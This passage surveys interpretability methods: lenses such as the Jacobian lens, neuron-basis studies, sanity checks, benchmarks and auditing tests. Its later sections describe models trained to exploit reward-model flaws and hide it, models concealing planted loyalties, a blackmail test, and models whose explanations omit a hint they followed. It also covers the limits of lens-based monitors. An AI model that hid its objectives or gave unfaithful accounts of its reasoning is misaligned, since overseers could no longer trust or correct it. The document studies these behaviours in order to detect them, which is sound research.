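The logit lens applies the model's output matrix, $W_U$, directly to a middle-layer activation. The readout is

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)),$$

where "norm" is the rescaling step the model normally applies first. It becomes less reliable in earlier layers, which may arrange information differently.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call the logit lens brittle and add a correction. For each layer, they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a shift $b_\ell$ so that applying the logit lens to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ gives predictions close to the model's final ones. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, this tuned lens was more predictive, more reliable and less biased than the logit lens.

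A lens can predict the model's output well without showing what the activation contains. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when a text is about a spider and 0 otherwise, and a later layer raises the score for "eight" whenever that coordinate exceeds 0.5. Because the coordinate predicts the higher score, a tuned lens will learn to read "eight" from it, even though the activation at this layer represents only that the text is about a spider.

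### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a lens based on cause and effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change to a middle-layer activation would change the final one. The answer is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian, which they average over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

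$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t \leq t'}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}.$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $t$ is the token whose activation changes, and $t'$ is the same token or any later one. A Jacobian from one prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to require. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and continue as with the logit lens:

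$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Take a model with two coordinates and two words. In the final layer, the first coordinate is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "ant". Two prompts give these Jacobians and this average:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 1.0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.6 \\ 1.0 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}, \quad J = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

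For the middle-layer activation (1, 3), the logit lens uses the coordinates directly as scores, so it ranks "ant" above "spider", 3 to 1. Later layers mostly swap the two coordinates. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, accounts for this by multiplying the activation by $J$, which gives (2.5, 1.2) and ranks "spider" first.

The J-lens also avoids the tuned lens's mistake with "eight". Raising the spider coordinate from 1 to 1.01 doesn't cross the threshold of 0.5, so the score for "eight" doesn't change and its derivative is zero. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the paper publicly at Anthropic's request, similarly explains that a tiny change doesn't set off further processing, so the lens reads only what is already there. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a prompt required an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output. They preferred even the plain logit lens for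 such prompts.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, which the researchers call a J-lens vector. They can exchange two concepts by measuring how much of each vector an activation contains and swapping the amounts. If "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and "ant" is (0, 1, 0), the activation (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7). Real J-lens vectors are rarely perpendicular, so the general formula is

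$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the two vectors, the pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ finds the amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout at middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. The test was repeated across 50 such questions, with each replacement concept drawn at random from the same category. The model's top answer matched the replacement in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

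Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the "spider" vector already contained some of the "8" vector, and the swap just inserted the new answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

The same swap can change a model's answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, especially with number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for those words.

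### A small but influential part of the activation

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so with enough J-lens vectors one could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and don't allow negative coefficients. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

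To test whether the J-space part of a concept's representation matters more than the rest, the researchers built representations from average activations, without the J-lens. They split each one into its J-space part and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each. In the reporting task, the model picks an item such as a sport and names it, and a swap succeeds if the new item is among the model's top five words. In the two-step questions, the new answer must rank first.

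| What they swapped | Reporting an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part held only about 6–7% of the variance in the reporting task and 10–15% in the two-step questions, yet it accounted for most of the effect in both. The reporting result partly follows from the method, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the words a model produces. The two-step result is stronger evidence, since the model never outputs the intermediate concept.

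Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the finding more strongly, claiming that Claude reports the contents of its J-space when someone asks about its thoughts. The experiments show that changing the J-space usually changes the report, but this doesn't guarantee that the report is complete or accurate.

Much of the model's work doesn't depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" there while the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout for both kinds of task, so seeing a word there doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand.

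A readout can also make the opposite error and miss something the model is tracking. When researchers asked the model to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, but no number appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked about line length. A monitor that searched the readout for a count would have falsely indicated that the model wasn't keeping one.

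### Nanda's review and replication

Nanda accepts the paper's central claim that models keep something like a working memory, where they store intermediate results for many later computations to use. He found the swaps in multi-step reasoning the most convincing evidence. He was also struck by an arithmetic example in which the model calculates $(4+17) \times 2 + 7$ and the readout shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Ordinary activation patching showed that the same layers mattered.

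Nanda considered a simpler explanation for the two-step questions. The model might combine a general "Frenchness" direction with an "is a capital city" direction to get "Paris", without working out "France" as a separate step. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should be about equally effective at the same layers, but in Anthropic's experiments they weren't. He and two students reproduced several of the main experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. On some of the prompts he examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation may hold in some cases.

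Nanda is less persuaded by experiments in which the model writes long responses after an intervention. In Anthropic's blackmail test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout, and removing their directions could make the model behave harmfully. But the intervention may simply have stopped the model from writing those words, which would change the rest of its response. He suspects that deleting the words from the model's output vocabulary would also have a substantial effect, so that is an obvious baseline to run.

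Nanda also wants data on how often the J-lens gives false positives, and he thinks other methods, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes, may find the working memory too. He rates the J-lens as about as useful as SAEs, good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them. In one of Anthropic's examples, the readout showed that the model had recognised some suspicious search results as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack it. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation himself.

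A reader of the review tested a released J-lens on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, while a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

Fitting a J-lens takes little data. Nanda's replication used 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, and the original paper's tests suggest that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000. But the J-lens may not work on every model. A forum user who fitted one to GPT-2 found that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. Fitting the J-lens on five times as many texts made almost no difference. GPT-2 is small and old, so it may lack the kind of working memory that the J-lens finds in larger models.

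### Concepts that one fixed map misses

The J-lens can only return single tokens. A model may well have a concept for New Zealand, but if its vocabulary splits the name in two, the concept has no J-lens vector of its own. Nanda's team found an example in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the readout on ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry without context. Steering against them made the model worse at identifying the type of text. The result is preliminary, since steering can also damage a model's performance in general. If it holds up, similar concepts may exist in models whose vocabularies have no token for them.

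The template lens addresses this problem with a longer list of words and phrases. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release of lenses for open models, includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with 13,174 entries, among them "ice cream" and "New Zealand". Each entry has its own direction at every layer, and the lens ranks the entries by the cosine similarity between their directions and the activation. It covers more concepts than the J-lens, but only those somebody put on the list.

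The J-lens also works poorly in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found its readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The R-lens changes how the derivatives are calculated there, without changing the model's ordinary activations. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step and part of the MLP's activation function as constants. Where an MLP multiplies two numbers, the R-lens halves both derivatives.

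Halving the derivatives corrects for double counting. If the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The derivative with respect to each number is the other number, so multiplying each number by its derivative gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$, which add to 12. Halving the derivatives brings the total back to 6. This makes the readout clearer in early layers, but by design the readout no longer measures the exact effect of a small change.

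The same direction can also mean different things in different contexts, which is a harder problem. In Othello-GPT, a direction that marks the current player's discs corresponds to black on odd moves and white on even moves. If a small increase along it raises the score for "black" by 1 on odd moves and lowers it by 1 on even moves, the average derivative is 0. The J-lens would show nothing, even though the model can compute the colour by taking the turn into account.

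Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a J++ lens that partly separates contexts. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines these Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's derivatives and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

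The result is still one linear map per layer, so it can't solve the Othello problem. Suppose odd and even moves form separate clusters, with derivatives of 1 and −1. Weighting these derivatives by $a$ and $b$ and adding them gives $a - b$, which is the same on every move. If $a - b$ is positive, the readout is right on odd moves and reversed on even ones. A different map for each cluster would solve this, but would also make the lens more flexible and harder to check.

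By late November, there were enough variants that *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) arranged them in a family tree. The post uses "lens" for anything that turns activations into output that people can more or less interpret, and it points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing lenses.

### The return to single neurons

A lens reads directions in the residual stream, whose coordinates an engineer could rotate freely. Neurons in the MLP blocks aren't arbitrary in this way. The network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so mixing them would change what it computes. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is

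$$a = \text{SiLU}(g^\top x)\,(u^\top x),$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $g$ and $u$ are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed output vector $w$ to the residual stream. Since $a$ can be negative, the same neuron can add $w$ on some inputs and subtract it on others.

Researchers largely gave up on single neurons because the neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped make the original case for superposition. The best-known evidence was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

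He also retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99–100% in the new version. On this account, the confusion came from faults in the architecture and researchers' tools, and is not evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

Cammarata reports preliminary checks on the language model Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

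Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and counts it as reasonable growth from a single idea. He admits that the percentages depend on such decisions and on how much weak activity one includes, but says that when his team looks closely at a neuron's supposedly unrelated jobs, they almost always find a connection. A determined reader can find a connection between most pairs of things, so the estimate needs a control, such as asking the same readers to explain random directions or texts from two different neurons.

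The essay attracted a lot of attention and some sharp objections. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

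Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a neuron can have a recognisable function even if nobody knows how it works with thousands of others to produce an answer. Potts's objection is fair when applied to the essay, which is explicitly a working hypothesis, but Goodfire soon published more systematic evidence.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Researchers usually have a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most, as they do with SAE features. *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that a single description becomes vague when the neuron has several roles, and that most methods never refine the description by checking it against the neuron's actual activity.

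Goodfire's companion paper deals with both. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. They grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" according to which other parts of the network drive it and use its output. Most neurons had one mode or one that dominated. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

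- **Detection:** a judge used the description to tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. When these predictions replaced the neuron's strong activations, they recovered 73% of the performance lost by removing the neuron, out of the amount that could be recovered.
- **Writing:** a model wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

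Simulation is the most demanding of these, because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. Detection is easier, because a description that says only "Colorado" will usually separate passages about Colorado from random text, even if the neuron has another role. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

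They also found that few neurons matter at any one time. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. For the same rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons per token and the largest 21.5%. The largest model has so many more neurons that it still had to keep about twenty times as many. Explaining a prediction neuron by neuron therefore means examining far more neurons in a larger model.

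testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, which is that the results depend on the prompts used to study the neurons. One of the main reasons for examining a network is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried. A description that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations.

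### What neurons add to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest judging a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream as well as by what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel and to one about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

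They use this idea to answer three objections to studying neurons. One objection is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Another is that a model represents the same concept differently from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

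The remaining objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still use them to work out how the model recalls it.

The 1% figure depends partly on asking what a neuron outputs instead of what activates it. A neuron that adds "John" for both a Gospel writer and a piece of software has one output but is active on two unrelated subjects, so an auditor who saw it active couldn't tell which subject the model was processing. Shone and Dunlap also interpret the output vectors with the J-lens, so their count may miss concepts that the lens can't match to a word. Their experiments that switch neurons off or move the neurons' outputs are a useful check because they don't depend on which words the lens assigns.

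In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare neurons with trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, which is a good result given that they need no training. In AxBench, however, prompting steered better than any trained method it tested.

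Analysing neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In another case study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to suppress the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped show how. Ordinary tests can miss this difference because a model may respond in the same way whether the knowledge is suppressed or gone.

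### Choosing which words and neurons to report

A linear lens is easier to check than an NLA in that, once its matrix is fixed, the same activation always gives the same ranking of words, which anyone can recalculate. The lens also can't generate a detailed, made-up story, whereas the models behind the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues often do. A reader can still make one up from a selection of the words.

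An investigator who reads the top 10 tokens at 25 layers for a 200-token prompt has 50,000 entries to look through. If "fake" appeared by chance in one of every 10,000 entries, the investigator would still expect to find it five times. Finding it in a transcript of a safety test would look like evidence that the model had recognised the test, unless someone had also counted how often the word appears in comparable ordinary transcripts.

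Choosing neurons requires similar judgement. Shone and Dunlap used either a simple similarity search or a Claude agent to select neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readouts. A neuron's weights are fixed, but when an agent selects the neuron, the method again relies on a language model's interpretation.

The simplest remedy is to choose the word or neuron, the layers and a threshold before looking at the transcripts, then apply the same choices to matched controls. Gurnee and colleagues use the J-lens similarly when they score activations against a single chosen word instead of ranking the whole vocabulary. Used this way, the lens is a linear probe that needs no labelled training data, and researchers can measure the false-positive rate that Nanda asks for.

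## How can a method be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network, so researchers test their methods indirectly. Some run a method on a network that has learned nothing, to see whether the method still produces a finding. Others build an algorithm or a behavior into a network and check whether the method recovers it, or write down a prediction before looking at the data. These tests can expose a bad method, but a method that passes them may still give a false explanation of an ordinary network.

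### Networks with nothing to find

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

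Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The method would outline a bird even if the model's layers were randomised, so the outline doesn't explain why the trained model answered "bird", however convincing it looks.

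Some other methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 1, 1) and the trained network's gradients are (0.4, −0.2, 0.7, −0.5). The map is (0, 0, 0.7, −0.5). If random weights give the gradients (−0.3, 0.6, −0.4, 0.8), the map is (0, 0, −0.4, 0.8). Both maps highlight the last two pixels, although the signs have reversed. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in real images. The bird stayed visible in the map after they randomised several blocks of layers, while the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost immediately.

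Later work found problems with the randomisation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that maps of pure noise score very well because they never resemble each other. A correct map may also stay the same when the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, so the map should leave the lake blank even when the top layers are random. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation predicted the changes much better than plain gradients did, which reverses their order in the randomisation test.

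The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task. When *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Randomisation tests are an easy way to find suspect methods, but they don't rank methods well.

### A null distribution, worked by hand

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with what the same method finds in networks that lack the mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, since sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and flexible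 alignment maps also return plausible results on random networks.

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 72% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. We randomise the network's weights 19 times and train a new probe each time. The 19 accuracies form a null distribution, which shows how well the method does when there is no learned mechanism to find. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $T_1, \ldots, T_B$ are the scores from $B$ random networks, the p-value is

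$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}.$$

If two of the 19 random networks reach 72% or more, then $\hat{p} = 3/20 = 0.15$. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the probe's accuracy is not good evidence that training made sentiment easier to read.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran this test on BERT with 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 random copies of the network. Probes on every layer of the trained model comfortably beat guessing, but none significantly beat probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random copies. The other layers still contain grammatical information, but the probe can't show that training put it there.

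A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. This time, the random copies kept the trained word embeddings, so the comparison isolated what the later layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after random layers. The trained layers explained more than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

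These experiments show that the choice of null determines what a result means. A random rotation of the activations is one of the easier nulls to run, but it would be useless for a linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match. It is a good test of a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes the neurons together.

### Testing many hypotheses at once

The salmon's apparent brain activity came from testing many places without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability researchers have at least as many opportunities to make this mistake. If a team checks 50 directions in each of 12 layers for a link with sentiment, it runs 600 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about 30 will look significant even if none of the directions has anything to do with sentiment.

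The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The smallest p-value that $B$ random networks can give is $1/(B+1)$, so the team would need 11,999 of them to reach this threshold. It could instead compare the trained network's best score out of 600 with each random network's best score out of 600. The null distribution then includes the search, so the threshold can stay at 0.05, and 19 random networks are enough to reach it.

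Neither approach helps when several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two components, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If we ablate B to 0, the output still equals the input, so a circuit containing only A looks perfect. A circuit containing only B looks perfect for the same reason. The two circuits are the same size, so we can't choose between them by preferring the smaller one or by repeating the ablation on more inputs.

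A different intervention separates them. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit that contains both. In a large network we often don't know which intervention to try, and the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit instead of choosing one.

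### Compiling a known program into a network

Running a method on random networks can reveal false positives. To test whether the method also finds real structure, researchers need a network whose algorithm they know. With *Tracr* (2023), a researcher writes the algorithm in RASP, a programming language designed for transformer operations, and a compiler converts it into transformer weights. Miller and colleagues used a compiled model to show that the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct.

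Compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). They also often have more layers than they need and much wider activations than ordinary transformers, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). A method could do well on compiled networks and fail wherever features overlap.

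Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to follow known algorithms. An existing technique swaps activations between inputs during training and rewards the network for responding as the algorithm would, but components that should do nothing can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes $3x+2$, and we assign that whole calculation to component $a$. Two other components should do nothing, but they store $b = x$ and $c = -x$, and the output is $a + b + c$. The output is always right because $b$ and $c$ cancel out. If we run the network on $x = 1$ and swap in the value of $a$ from $x = 2$, the output is $8 + 1 - 1 = 8$, which matches the algorithm. But if we swap only $b$, the output is $5 + 2 - 1 = 6$, when it should still be $5$.

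Their stricter version also swaps the components that should be idle and penalises any change in the output. They trained each of their main networks until it passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. The benchmark contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the name task, in which a model has to predict the name of the person who received an object.

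To check how realistic their networks were, Gupta and colleagues compared three networks on each of 11 tasks: a compiled network, one of their own, and one trained normally. They removed the parts that a circuit-search method had rejected at various thresholds and recorded the accuracy. The accuracy of their networks was closer to that of the normally trained ones than the accuracy of the compiled networks was.

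The benchmark also distinguished between methods that earlier studies could not separate. ACDC, which removes connections that have little effect when ablated, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). But each network performs a single small task and has too few features to need superposition. The training also ensures that the idle components are harmless only on the kinds of input it used. A method that fails here is probably unreliable, but success on such small networks is much weaker evidence that a method will work on a language model.

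### A benchmark with one known answer

*MIB* compares methods on actual language models. Its circuit track scores a circuit $C$ by how much of the full model $N$'s logit difference $m$ it recovers, where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A single circuit's score depends on the size the researcher chooses for it. MIB therefore tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measures the average distance between $f$ and 1, where 0 is best. This average weights every percentage point of size equally, so half of the weight goes to circuits that contain more than half of the model.

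Exact patching takes a separate run for every connection, so most of the methods estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching estimates that replacing an activation $h$ with $h'$ will change $m$ by

$$(h' - h)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}.$$

If $m = \text{ReLU}(h - 1)$, $h = 0$ and $h' = 3$, the true change in $m$ is 2. The gradient at 0 is 0, so the gradient estimate is also 0. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between $h$ and $h'$. At 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, so the estimate is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$.

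MIB also includes one model with a planted circuit for the name task. Because the researchers know which connections belong to the circuit, they can calculate AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

| Method | Distance on GPT-2 (lower is better) | AUROC on the planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
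| The same, with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

*MIB* ranks integrated gradients over inputs first across all tasks and models, but on the one model with a known answer, that method trails most of the others in the table. Exact patching, the best method on GPT-2, does worse than random scores on the known-answer model, where reversing its ranking would raise its AUROC to 0.72. *MIB* suggests that exact patching did poorly because it was too slow to run on as many examples, and because the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of ablating many together. One small planted circuit can't overturn a ranking based on four language models, but the disagreement suggests that a method can find connections that reproduce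 a model's output without finding the right ones. For GPT-2, only how well the connections reproduce the output can be measured.

The benchmark's other track tests methods for locating a variable in a model's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall, and SAE features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation. When the variable was a city's country and the model was Llama-3.1, the average success rate of swaps was 58% with DAS, 53% with selected coordinates and 50% with selected SAE features. DAS had an advantage because it trains its directions to maximise this same success rate.

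A low score may also mean that the researchers proposed the wrong variable. In one task, the variable is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. If we take 17 + 25 and swap in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Every method did poorly, and on Gemma-2 they were at chance. *MIB* suggests that the models may not carry a 1 at all, or may store the carry nonlinearly. The benchmark can't distinguish a method that failed from one that correctly found nothing.

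*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Averaging the scores of several circuit methods often helped, though the best method depended on the measure. In the variable track, one team raised the success rate for countries from 58% to 70% by adding nonlinear layers during DAS training. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues' reversible maps did. A simpler version with a single fixed nonlinear function did equally well on countries, so the gain did not need much extra flexibility. On the carried 1 in Llama-3.1, it scored about the same as DAS.

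### Planting a habit and hiring auditors

Safety researchers often want to know about a model's objectives more than its circuits. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a version of Claude and had other researchers look for it. They trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a fourth team that could only converse with the model did not.

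This was a fairer test than most because the auditors didn't know what they were looking for. But it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, since the three successful teams had both the weights and the training data. Marks has noted that searching the training data by meaning, which needs no access to activations, was competitive with SAEs. Automated auditors without the training data rarely found a similar objective, even with natural language autoencoders.

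One model with one planted behaviour is a small sample. AuditBench, a 2026 suite, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that only send the model prompts, and some tools that worked well on their own did not help it. Behaviours that a model had learned from synthetic documents were much easier to uncover than those it had learned from demonstrations.

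That last result makes it hard to know whether a method that works on planted traits would also work on natural ones. Developers plant a trait by training the model briefly on one theme, which may leave an unusually concentrated trace in the activations. A trait that emerges gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a trace. If two ways of planting the same behaviour can differ so much in difficulty, a natural trait could be harder than either.

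Natural faults with a confirmed cause would be a better test, but they are rare. One example is the tendency of an early version of Opus 4.6 to answer in Russian, which Anthropic traced to faulty training data. A collection of such cases would let auditors practise on problems that nobody designed.

### Deciding in advance what would refute a claim

A research team can also test its own claims more strictly by stating beforehand what result would count against them. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability to produce claims that others can refute and reproduce. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) makes a detailed attempt at this in examining how models explain their own answers.

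The experiment adds a sentence to multiple-choice questions, saying that an expert has chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, two of the models mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time, and the third did so 6.4% of the time. The experiment was meant to test whether the computation behind the explanation nevertheless uses the added sentence.

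Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets: one for developing the methods, one for choosing the settings, and one for a single final analysis. The main method fits a direction that represents which option the expert named, edits the activation along it, and measures the effect $\theta$ on the first word of the explanation. A control direction comes from the same procedure with the option labels scrambled, and has the effect $\theta_0$. The share of the effect that the control reproduces is

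$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}.$$

To pass, the real direction needed an effect clearly different from zero, the control's effect had to be close to zero, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $R$ had to be below 0.5. Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules before opening the final set.

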